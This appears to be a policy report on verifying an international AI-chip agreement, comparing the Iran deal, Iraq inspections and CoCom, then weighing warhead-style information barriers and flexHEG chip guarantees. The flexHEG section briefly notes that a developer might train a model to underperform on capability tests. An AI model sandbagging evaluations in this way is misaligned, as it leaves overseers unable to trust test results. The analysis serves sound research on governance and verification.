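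The low totals are therefore weak evidence of how much Iran was buying. A licensing channel records only the sales that people submit to it, and the panel that used to investigate other sales no longer existed. Negotiators who replaced chip controls with approved sales would face the same gap if they also disbanded the investigators who look for smuggled chips.

### Watching parts and ore

The inspectors' new powers were more valuable than the channel. Ordinary inspections account for nuclear material, so a country could build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, without inspectors knowing how many it had. The 2015 deal let the IAEA monitor centrifuge parts too. Iran had to declare every rotor tube (the part that spins) and every bellows (the flexible joint between sections of tube). Inspectors counted and numbered them, and used cameras and seals to track new ones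 from the workshop onwards. They also tracked uranium concentrate from the mills.

| What inspectors watched | Agreed duration | What Iran would have had to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium concentrate | 25 years | A second supply of uranium |
| Rotor tubes and bellows | 20 years | A second workshop for centrifuge parts |
| Enrichment at Natanz, the main plant | 15 years | A second enrichment plant |

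A secret bomb programme would have needed everything in the last column. Tracking those items depended on an accurate first count, because parts that Iran had hidden before 2016 would never appear in the inspectors' records. Proposals to follow every AI chip from the factory rest on the same idea, and they too depend on an accurate first count.

Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again. If it objected to a visit to an undeclared site, Iran had 14 days to settle the matter with the IAEA. The Joint Commission then had seven days to decide, and Iran had three to comply. Five of the commission's eight members could decide against Iran, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could do so without Russian or Chinese votes. When the United States left, only four of those votes remained, one short of the majority needed to order an inspection.

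### What Iran received

The deal gave Iran money, trade and a recognised enrichment programme, but no right to inspect the other parties. The UN sanctions ended, the EU lifted its oil embargo, the United States suspended its main nuclear-related sanctions on foreign companies, and Iran could use its frozen assets again. Its oil exports roughly doubled.

Both sides also needed to settle old accusations that Iran had worked on a bomb. Much of the evidence came from foreign intelligence services, and Iran called it forged. In July 2015 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a timetable for questions and answers. That December the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a bomb until the end of 2003 and had done some work afterwards, but that none of this had gone beyond studies and acquiring some skills. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009. The agency's board then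 closed the file without requiring Iran to confess or the agency to accept Iran's account.

The settlement lasted a little over two years. In 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu displayed it on television a week before President Trump left the deal. The IAEA asked about places linked to the old work and found traces of uranium at some of them. Iran never explained the traces to the agency's satisfaction, and on 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. An agreement on chips would also need a way to handle foreign intelligence, since a tip about an undeclared data centre may be the only evidence of hidden capacity.

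### The United States leaves

The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits when Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018. Verification was working, but it did not oblige either government to keep to the deal. Trump objected mainly to the terms, because the limits on enrichment would expire and the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. He also cited the archive as proof that Iran had lied about its past. Supporters of the deal could reply that the archive mostly concerned work before 2003, which the IAEA already knew about in outline, and that leaving would end the best means of detecting new work.

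American sanctions returned in full that November. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed the deal's limits, starting in 2019 with the size of its uranium stock. The European members could not make up for Iran's lost trade because companies feared losing access to the American market.

Iran then cut back the monitoring. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist the IAEA associated with Iran's past bomb work, and Iran's parliament passed a law to reduce inspections unless sanctions ended. From 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the other "voluntary transparency measures", Byrne Nason reports. Ordinary inspections continued. Iran cited clauses of the 2015 deal that it said allowed the cuts when other parties did not meet their commitments.

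A temporary understanding kept the IAEA's cameras running, but the recordings stayed in Iran and the agency could not view them. Iran would hand them over if sanctions ended. Iran extended this arrangement until 24 June 2021. The agency hoped to use the recordings eventually to fill the gap in its knowledge. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticised Iran, Iran removed 27 cameras and other equipment. The IAEA has since said it has lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran has made. Putting the cameras back would not solve this, because inspectors would have to count everything again and trust that Iran had shown them all of it.

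### The strikes and the return of sanctions

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% used in bombs and far above the deal's limit of 3.67%. By the agency's yardstick, this would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was nearly 50 times the agreed limit of 202.8 kilograms, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025).

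On 12 June, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, according to a Reuters report relayed by Weiss (2026) in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*. Israel attacked on 13 June, and inspectors have never seen the plant. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 21 June, and within weeks President Masoud Pezeshkian put into force a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

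Britain, France and Germany then used a provision of the 2015 resolution known as snapback. Permanent members of the Security Council can normally veto new sanctions, but snapback let them veto the continuation of sanctions relief. Once a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the relief would end unless the Council voted within 30 days to continue it. The three countries complained on 28 August 2025. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted on 19 September to keep the relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, so the vote failed without a veto. The six old resolutions returned at the end of 27 September, and Iran said it would suspend a deal it had made with the agency that month to resume inspections.

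China and Russia had accepted this device in 2015, but they rejected its use. Together with Iran, they argued that the three European countries had broken the deal themselves and had not properly completed the dispute procedure, and that the whole resolution had expired on 18 October 2025. At a Security Council meeting in 2026, a delegate complained that two members had blocked the report of the revived sanctions committee, according to a United Nations transcript. China told the Council that year that the subject had "already been terminated", according to the UN Security Council's *Non-proliferation*. Two permanent members therefore act as though the sanctions do not exist. Even if a chip agreement included a penalty that nobody could veto, powers that objected to the penalty might not enforce it, as happened here.

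Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025, but a second war began on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear facilities again. On 13 November 2026 the agency reported that it had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. It said it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, and suggested that Iran readmit inspectors in small steps. Its board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September. The latest estimate of Iran's stock is still 440.9 kilograms, as of June 2025. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the failure to verify the stock is not evidence that Iran has diverted it.

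### Did inspections help the attackers?

Iranian officials have made several versions of this charge, some much stronger than others. The most specific concerned IAEA cameras that filmed the production of centrifuge parts at a workshop in Karaj. Saboteurs damaged the workshop in June 2021, and Iranian officials later suggested that the attackers had exploited the cameras. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called the idea absurd and said the cameras stored their pictures and could not transmit them. That December Iran allowed new cameras after the agency agreed to let Iranian security officials examine a sample camera. Iran published no proof of its suspicion, and that inspection seems to have been enough to make progress on the dispute.

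In June 2025 Iranian state media published documents that they said had been captured from Israel and showed the IAEA giving Israel the names of nuclear scientists. No independent body appears to have authenticated them. Israel also had other sources. In 2007 the Security Council had published a sanctions list naming Fakhrizadeh and another scientist, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who survived a bombing in 2010 and was killed by Israel in June 2025. The stolen archive contained more names. So the sanctions may have exposed these men more than the inspections did.

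Iran also accused the agency of giving Israel a pretext, because the board censured Iran a day before the attack. Grossi replied that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. His reply answers the charge that the agency made the case for war, but it doesn't rule out that an inspector passed on information. That suspicion had some basis, since American intelligence had exploited UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s. But there is still no public evidence that confidential inspection data guided the strikes.

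The agency's ordinary reports, however, showed every member state, including Israel and the United States, how much uranium Iran had and what machines it was running at each site, and journalists usually obtained them within hours. These figures could have helped the attackers choose what to hit first, though they weren't needed to find the main plants. Iranian exiles had exposed Natanz in 2002, and Western governments had exposed Fordow in 2009.

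Iran's best argument is that inspections after the American bombing could have helped its attackers. Radio Farda, an American-funded Persian-language broadcaster, reported that less than a week after the bombing Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused Grossi of "malicious intent" for asking to visit the damaged sites. Even without a leak, an honest report on what had survived would have shown the attackers what was left to bomb, and they attacked again eight months later. The IAEA acknowledges that the strikes created an "unprecedented situation", but it still has a duty to account for the uranium. A register of which data centres hold which chips could also serve as a target list, although satellites can already find the largest data centres.

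## What separates monitoring that rivals accepted from monitoring they rejected?

Iran never proved that inspectors had helped its attackers. In Iraq, the US government admitted that it had eavesdropped on Iraqi security services through a UN inspection body, and reporters alleged that it had gone much further. The Western committee that kept technology from the Soviet bloc ended better, because Russia joined its successor. Iraq and the committee, together with the Cold War, Iran, and the end-use visits in China, provide enough cases to compare, but not enough to prove much.

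### Inspectors in Iraq

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work and all missiles with a range above 150 km. Iraq accepted these terms as part of the ceasefire. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the chemical, biological and missile work, and left the nuclear checks to the IAEA. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere without notice.

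By March 1999 UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 banned missiles that Iraq had imported, and had disposed of more than 88,000 chemical munitions or certified their disposal, according to the United Nations' *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999). But Iraq hid the full extent of its biological weapons programme until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

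UNSCOM and the IAEA also designed a way to monitor Iraq's imports after the UN embargo ended. The Security Council approved it unanimously in March 1996, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996). The rules appear in the United Nations' *Letter Dated 7 December 1995* (1995):

1. Iraq tells a joint UNSCOM–IAEA office about a planned purchase of a listed item, and the office gives the purchase a number.
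2. The supplier's government sends its own notice before shipment, naming the seller, the goods, the buyer and the expected date.
3. Inspectors can tag the item when it arrives and later check that it is where Iraq said it would be.
4. If inspectors find an item that should have been on the notices but wasn't, they presume that Iraq bought it for banned weapons.

Iraq could buy most goods without anyone's approval, whereas Iran later needed approval for every listed purchase. Iraq and the supplier's government each had to report a purchase, so Iraq could hide one only if the supplier's government also failed to report it. The rules also covered goods shipped to another country and then redirected to Iraq, which is how smugglers allegedly move chips to China through Southeast Asia.

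A delegate told the Council that the system would serve Iraq's interests by encouraging companies to trade with the country, according to a United Nations record of the debate. Iraq saw little of that benefit. The Council allowed exceptions for civilian goods but kept the main embargo until after the American invasion in 2003.

### What American intelligence did

UNSCOM relied on governments for much of its technical equipment and most of its staff, who stayed on their governments' payrolls. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who first ran it, recalled that American team leaders reported directly to Washington during a 1991 inspection until he stopped them, according to Gellman (1999) in the Washington Post.

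The best-documented spying was an eavesdropping operation called Shake the Tree, which used commercial scanners to intercept the radio messages of Iraqis who were hiding evidence from inspectors. UNSCOM's leaders knew about it, and Washington confirmed it in January 1999. Some of these Iraqis also belonged to Saddam's inner circle, and a senior American official called the extra intelligence "a kind of windfall". According to the Arms Control Association, newspapers citing sources in the UN secretary-general's office reported that this information had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

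Gellman described another operation, which he said UNSCOM's leaders had not authorised. The commission had cameras at more than 300 sites, and in 1996 it began sending their pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. According to Gellman, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence officers, who hid antennas inside them and intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. Most of the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons.

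His evidence came from classified documents and unnamed officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relays apart and should have found anything odd. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that the White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not comment on whether it had kept UNSCOM in the dark. In January an official had flatly denied placing American agents on UN teams, but by March government spokesmen would not repeat the denial. The story is therefore probably true in outline, but it remains unproved.

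The inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before the air strikes and three weeks before the first newspaper reports of spying, so the reports did not end the inspections. Iraq had also been obstructing the inspectors for years. But the reports made it harder to send inspectors back. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that Russia was calling for UNSCOM's abolition. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, announced that he would not seek another term.

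UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002. Without them, American analysts relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), in which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman draw on official American inquiries. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in March 2003.

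### Rules for a new inspectorate

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. The new chairman, Hans Blix, wrote an organisational plan, published by the United Nations (2000), that tried to keep governments at a distance:

- Most staff would be UN employees, on UN pay, and could not take instructions from any government. Blix could accept experts on loan only in special circumstances.
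- Apart from Blix himself, a single office would receive intelligence from governments, and it would share sensitive material only with people he chose.
- Intelligence would flow "one-way only", from governments to inspectors. Staff could still talk to the providers to clarify what they had sent.

Blix said he would immediately fire anyone who followed instructions from their own government, according to RFE/RL. These rules addressed the known abuses, but the exception for clarification left a gap, since an intelligence agency can learn what inspectors have found from their follow-up questions. A UN panel had also suggested in 1999 that the new commission might hear Iraqi complaints about inspections. Blix's plan had UNMOVIC's commissioners review its work and advise him, but did not mention complaints.

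Iraq rejected UNMOVIC anyway, and admitted its inspectors only when the United States was threatening war. They left just before the invasion, after less than four months. The case therefore cannot show whether better rules would have won Iraq's consent in calmer conditions.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The closest historical match for today's chip controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 the United States and its allies used it to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. Each member could veto another's sales of listed goods, while the Soviet Union had no say in the controls.

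CoCom did not become a joint body during the Cold War. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Two years later, CoCom's 17 members agreed that a committee aimed at the East no longer made sense, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. By then, Washington also worried that the embargo was hindering Russia's move from military to civilian industry.

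Russia wanted to join the replacement, but the United States objected because Russia was selling weapons to Iran. Other members refused to start without Russia. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, the dispute ended in June 1995, when Russia promised Vice President Al Gore that it would make no new arms contracts with Iran and would not sell it equipment for reprocessing nuclear fuel. The new group took its name from the Dutch town of Wassenaar, where its members reached agreement that December, and adopted its founding document in July 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1997).

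Governments kept using CoCom's control lists in their national rules while they negotiated its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose own lists drew heavily on them. But the new group has a different purpose and different powers. It is voluntary, does not target any particular group of states and gives members no veto over each other's sales, according to the Arms Control Association. Members tell each other about some of their exports, but there are no inspections.

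Russia went from being a target of export controls to being one of the suppliers applying them, which shows that a rival can adopt denial tools as its own. Russia's change is weak evidence that a rival would accept being checked with those tools, because the Wassenaar Arrangement does no such checking. It also took the collapse of the Soviet Union to bring the change about, and China has never joined the arrangement.

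Washington and Moscow cooperated to deny nuclear technology to other countries even while CoCom was denying technology to Moscow. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other countries began meeting in London to agree common rules for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose lists the UN later used for Iran. The two superpowers didn't need to check each other's nuclear arsenals for this, because each wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. China joined the group in 2004, the same year it agreed to American end-use visits. Scher and colleagues' plan for the United States and China to keep chips from countries outside an agreement could appeal to a similar shared interest.

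### When enough inspection is too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring has to do two things that conflict. It must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state gains an advantage in a war or an arms race. They build a model in which one state might secretly arm and another watches it. Leaving out their discount for future gains, the first state will keep a deal if:

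[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, at which point the other state discovers it. τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, so the square brackets contain the total chance of exposure. S is what the deal is worth compared with a breakdown, G is the gain from new weapons and k is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 10%, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8, so the chance of exposure must be at least 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. To reach 40%, monitoring has to catch at least a third of unfinished attempts. If satellites catch only one in ten, the two states need inspectors.

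But inspectors also learn things that would help in an attack. Coe and Vaynman therefore add an upper limit on openness, beyond which the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If inspections at that limit would catch a fifth of attempts to cheat, the two states can't make a deal, because any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would be too dangerous to allow.

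The theory fits the naval treaties between the world wars, which limited battleships and did not need inspectors because spies could easily count ships under construction. Governments never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which would have needed inspections. One reason was that Britain feared inspectors would discover how run-down its forces were. The theory also fits the Cold War, when satellites were enough to verify the 1972 agreements. In the 1980s American officials found a way to monitor a Soviet missile factory with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

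Iraq is their most striking case. Saddam's presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded him. The United States was meanwhile supporting plots to overthrow him. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to an inspection request would endanger the regime. The tapes are good evidence that the fear was real, but fear doesn't fully explain Iraq's resistance, since Iraq had a biological programme to hide in the early 1990s and hoped to restart its weapons work later.

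Iran fits Coe and Vaynman's theory less neatly. The theory helps explain why Iran opened its enrichment plants more readily than its military bases, and why it kept inspectors away from bombed sites in 2025. It doesn't explain why the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, since there is no sign that President Trump withdrew to exploit what inspectors had seen.

Their model also implies that if monitoring carried no military risk, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. That seems too strong. As Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out, both governments must first be willing to make a deal, and the design of the checks can't make them willing.

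For AI chips, the conflict between verification and secrecy would depend on what the agreement limited and which sites inspectors had to visit. Coe and Vaynman expect less of a problem where sites are few and large and hold few other secrets. A cap on only the biggest commercial data centres would meet those conditions fairly well, although the labs' methods are valuable secrets. A strict cap would meet them badly, since inspectors would have to search thousands of small buildings, some of them military. Chips are also hard to classify, because the same ones run shopping websites and military software. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such overlap between civilian and military uses makes agreements harder to design.

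### The cases side by side

The table scores each arrangement on six conditions that might make a rival more willing to accept monitoring. "Safeguard" means a rule or practical limit that stops a government from using the data for an attack. CoCom has no row because nobody asked the Soviet bloc to accept it. The scores are judgements, and several could reasonably be a step higher or lower.

| Case | Both sides monitored? | Joint control of data? | Limited intrusion? | Benefit in exchange? | Forum for disputes? | Safeguard against attack? | Result |
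|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Skies, 1955 | Yes | No | No | Little | No | No | Rejected |
| Satellites, 1972 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Accepted |
| INF inspections, 1987 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Accepted |
| UNSCOM, 1991 | No | No | No | Promised | Partly | Failed | Accepted after defeat, then obstructed |
| Wassenaar, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly needed | Russia joined |
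| UNMOVIC, 1999 | No | Partly | No | Promised | Partly | On paper | Rejected until war threatened |
| End-use visits in China, 2004 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | None known | Accepted |
| Iran deal, 2015 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, until 2018 | Yes | Partly | Accepted, then cut back |

The best-supported difference is that rivals got a benefit in exchange for accepting monitoring. Every government that accepted it without being defeated or threatened got something it wanted. Iran cut back the monitoring after it lost most of the benefit, and Iraq got little relief from the embargo. The pattern is similar for having a forum for disputes, but a forum can't hold an agreement together by itself. The Iran deal had an elaborate one, and Iran still cut back the monitoring.

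Whether monitoring covers both sides matters less than one might expect. Khrushchev rejected Open Skies, which would have applied to both superpowers, while China and Iran accepted checks that applied only to them. But both badly wanted something the other side controlled. Beijing's restrictions on buying the H20 and H200 suggest that American chips no longer give Washington that much influence, so China might now insist that the United States be monitored too.

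The table gives little evidence that rivals need joint control of data, since the United States and the Soviet Union each kept its own photographs and inspection reports. They also seem not to have needed a safeguard against attack in 1972, because both had nuclear weapons and neither could safely attack the other using what its satellites had seen. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the United States bombed both. China has them, so it may worry less about bombing than about the United States using chip data to tighten the embargo.

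Eight cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. Six yes-or-no conditions make 64 possible combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight. The cases aren't independent, because three involve the same two governments and the UN designed UNMOVIC in response to UNSCOM's failures. Conditions that fit are also easy to find when the results are already known.

Political change may matter more than any of the six. Gorbachev came to power two years before the INF Treaty, and Iran elected a more moderate president, Hassan Rouhani, five months before its interim deal. Russia joined Wassenaar only after the Soviet Union dissolved. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can open the way to arms control. Good design may then help governments conclude an agreement they already want.

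### How today's chip tools score

The chip tools were at this point by the end of 2026:

| Condition | Nvidia's location checks | Customer screening | End-use checks in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides monitored | No | No | No |
| Joint control of data | No | No | No |
| Limited intrusion | Partly, since Fleet Intelligence collects more than location | Partly, since it covers ownership and usage | Yes |
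| Benefit in exchange | Access to chips, which Beijing is restricting anyway | Access to rented chips, up to a limit | Access to American goods |
| Forum for disputes | None known | None between governments | Partly, through the 2004 understanding |
| Safeguard against hostile use | None known | None known | None known |

The last row covers hostile use in general, because the United States can use all three kinds of data to blacklist Chinese companies. UNMOVIC's one-way rule would forbid an inspector from passing such information to a government, but BIS is both the inspector and the government agency that blacklists the companies.

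End-use checks most resemble the monitoring that rivals have accepted, but they reveal the least about how a buyer uses its chips. An inspector could learn more about compliance with a compute limit from location checks and customer screening, but the only clear benefit China would get from them is access to chips that Beijing is already restricting.

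## Can chip mechanisms be designed so that both sides trust them?

The United States and its companies designed today's chip tools on their own, so Chinese engineers have little reason to trust them. A device for verifying an agreement would have to satisfy both governments. The host, whose data centre the other government is inspecting, must be sure the device reveals nothing beyond what the agreement requires. The inspector must be sure the device measures accurately and that the host hasn't tampered with it. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI computing, each would be both host and inspector.

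Weapons scientists have worked on this problem since the 1990s, because it comes up whenever one country wants to confirm that another is dismantling nuclear warheads.

### What warhead inspectors tried

Inspectors at a dismantlement site need to know whether a sealed container holds a warhead or a dummy. A radiation detector can help, because plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons in a recognisable pattern. But a detailed measurement would also reveal how the warhead is built, which no government wants to show a rival. If the inspectors bring the detector, the host may suspect that it secretly stores the measurement, and if the host provides it, the inspectors may suspect that it would approve a dummy.

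The usual answer is an information barrier. Engineers seal the detector and a computer in a shielded box, the computer compares the measurement with agreed thresholds, and the box shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed the idea under the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996, so that the agency could check plutonium from the two countries' weapons programmes without learning its exact shape or composition. A green light would mean that the container held more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium. American scientists demonstrated a system with an information barrier to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in August 2000. The initiative ended in 2002 with a draft legal agreement that the two countries never put into effect. Rival engineers could evidently work on such a device together, but nobody found out whether their governments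 would rely on it.

An information barrier protects the host's secrets, but the inspectors still have to trust the measuring device. One partial solution is to build many identical copies, so that the inspectors can choose one at random for the measurement and take others home to pull apart. They can't take home the one they used, because it might still contain secret data. But a host who wanted to cheat would have to rig every copy or guess which one the inspectors would choose. Britain and Norway tried another approach from 2007, designing an information barrier together so that each country's experts could question the other's choices.

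Some researchers have used very old electronics. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a measuring device for warhead inspections built around the 6502, a 1975 processor also used in the Apple II home computer. The processor's designers could hardly have planted a backdoor for such inspections decades in advance. It has only a few thousand transistors, so experts can examine all of them, and inspectors can buy their own copies second-hand.

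An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, too many for anyone to examine thoroughly, and a 1975 processor would be too slow to monitor the data going through it. But a monitoring device need not be as advanced as the chip it monitors. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that sensors and network equipment can be made without the newest factories. The two countries could make them together in an older plant, or test finished ones without destroying them.

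### How flexHEG would work

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would in effect put an information barrier around every AI chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) developed the design for ARIA, a British government research funding agency, and describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Engineers would put the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-protected enclosure, together with a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor.

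A check on a training cap might go like this:

1. A company trains a model on several thousand chips. The guarantee processor beside each chip counts the FLOP that the chip performs for that model.
2. The guarantee processors exchange signed messages, which let them add up the work of the whole run without counting any of it twice.
3. They produce a signed statement that the model took less than, say, 10²⁵ FLOP.
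4. Foreign inspectors check the signature. They learn that the run was below the cap, but not the exact total, the code or the data.

The same hardware could confirm a chip's rough location, show that a model scored below a set level on a test, or prove that nobody had ever trained a model above some threshold on a particular group of chips. This last proof is close to what inspectors would want for a declared data centre, but it would not cover chips outside the group. Tests of what a model can do are less reliable, because a developer might train the model to do badly on them, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult unsolved problem.

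If someone tried to open the enclosure, a circuit would erase the chip's secret signing key so that nobody could steal it and forge the chip's statements. The circuit could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Ansari describes other ways to build a meter into a chip. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together the blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one processor, but each would be physically exposed. H100s already count their own FLOP, and using those counters would be the cheapest option. But Nvidia meant them for finding faults, and the owner can reach them through the chip's firmware, so Ansari considers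 them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Ansari sees a guarantee processor as easier to protect but also as a single point of failure. Nobody has yet published how much routing all of a chip's traffic through one would slow the chip.

Ansari also thinks a device that reliably shows when someone has tampered with it may be enough, much as the IAEA relies on seals and cameras, and that an agreement should not demand one that nobody can break into. That would make flexHEG easier to build, but inspectors would have to visit regularly to check for tampering.

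### Who would hold the keys?

The chip's own signing key is easy to handle because it would stay inside the enclosure and nobody needs to hold it. Deciding who may change the software on the guarantee processor is harder, since that software determines what the processor reports and which jobs it allows. At present, a chip's manufacturer usually controls which system software can run on the chip. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to cancel the manufacturer's key and give that authority to an inspecting government.

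Petrie and colleagues leave open who would approve updates to a chip's guarantee processor, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of governments that must agree. They also suggest that the processor should stop the chip from running unless it regularly installs an update, perhaps every three months. These updates would fix security holes, but if Washington alone approved them, it could stop Chinese data centres within three months by withholding one.

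Requiring both governments to approve each update would remove that imbalance, but each could then shut down the other's chips by refusing. If either could approve an update alone, either could loosen the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider extending the life of old updates when governments disagree, and giving every chip baseline rules to fall back on. A government would probably insist that the baseline let its chips keep running, in which case refusing to cooperate would freeze the rules without stopping the chips.

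Baker and colleagues suggest a licensing system that avoids the veto. China could reserve a small, known group of its own chips to license the rest. American inspectors would monitor all communication with that group, so they would see every licence but couldn't refuse one. China could keep backup licensing chips in secure places in case someone sabotaged the main ones. The United States would give up the power to stop a violation automatically but would still detect it. Verification requires only detection, so this arrangement seems much more likely to be acceptable than a shared off-switch.

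### Why commercial security hardware may not be enough

Some of this technology is already on sale. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have introduced or announced versions of confidential computing, the encryption method that can also certify which program ran. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it to run tests confidentially in a pilot with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Adapting these products would be faster than designing new ones.

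Aarne and Petrie expect existing chip security features to fall short because companies designed them for commercial customers, not for governments that suspect each other. Chip companies rush to release new products, which tends to reduce security testing, and buyers often can't judge how secure a product is. A company's security features may also depend so heavily on its other proprietary systems that a rival manufacturer couldn't copy them. That would be a serious problem if Nvidia and Huawei both had to meet the same standard.

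The security record of commercial products supports these doubts. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Some products have become more secure. Hackers could often bypass an iPhone's startup checks in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. AI chips are harder to secure than phones in one respect, because under an agreement their security would have to hold up against their owner, who could have months alone with them. Security features also trade off against speed, and a flaw in the hardware might mean replacing millions of chips. That is the main reason Baker and colleagues want to consider separate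 verification devices.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly notes that confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store a model and run it entirely inside, with almost no general-purpose software for an attacker to exploit. Such a module would have much in common with flexHEG, so companies wanting to protect their models from theft might pay for part of the development.

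### Three ways to agree on a design

Aarne and Petrie describe three routes to a device that rival governments could trust.

| Route | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open an existing design to foreign review | Quick and fairly cheap | Reviewers might miss a flaw that the original designers planted |
| Design a new device together | Each side can question every choice as the other makes it | Needs rivals to cooperate closely, probably for years |
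| Have each bloc build overlapping parts | Each side can trust the part it built | More expensive and complicated, and still needs an enclosure that both trust |

Reviewers could begin with open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security hardware. A government might still worry that these designs contain subtle weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Those suspicions would make Chinese reviewers wary of starting from an American design, and American reviewers would be just as wary of one from Huawei.

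A joint project would make weaknesses harder to hide, because engineers would have to justify each choice against the alternatives. If someone insisted on an odd component for no good technical reason, the others could choose a different one. Aarne and Petrie think joint design matters most for the enclosure. Experts can check software and chip logic fairly rigorously after someone else has designed them, but the science of physical protection is less developed.

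If the governments can't cooperate that closely, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every message would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. An American backdoor would then be useless unless the Chinese processor behaved the same way. A third country could trust the device too, provided it didn't think Washington and Beijing were colluding. Both governments would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one country's enclosure inside the other's. As an example, they say the extra cost of security might rise from 5% with one set of parts to 10% with two.

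But with this design, either government could program its processor to disagree on purpose, which would lock the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in having one bloc build the guarantee processor for the other's chips, and recommend against it. They think that arrangement might work for enclosures, though. The United States would build the enclosures around Chinese chips and China those around American ones, so each would have good reason to make them hard to open. Each builder would have to be kept away from the finished devices, since it would know their weak points best.

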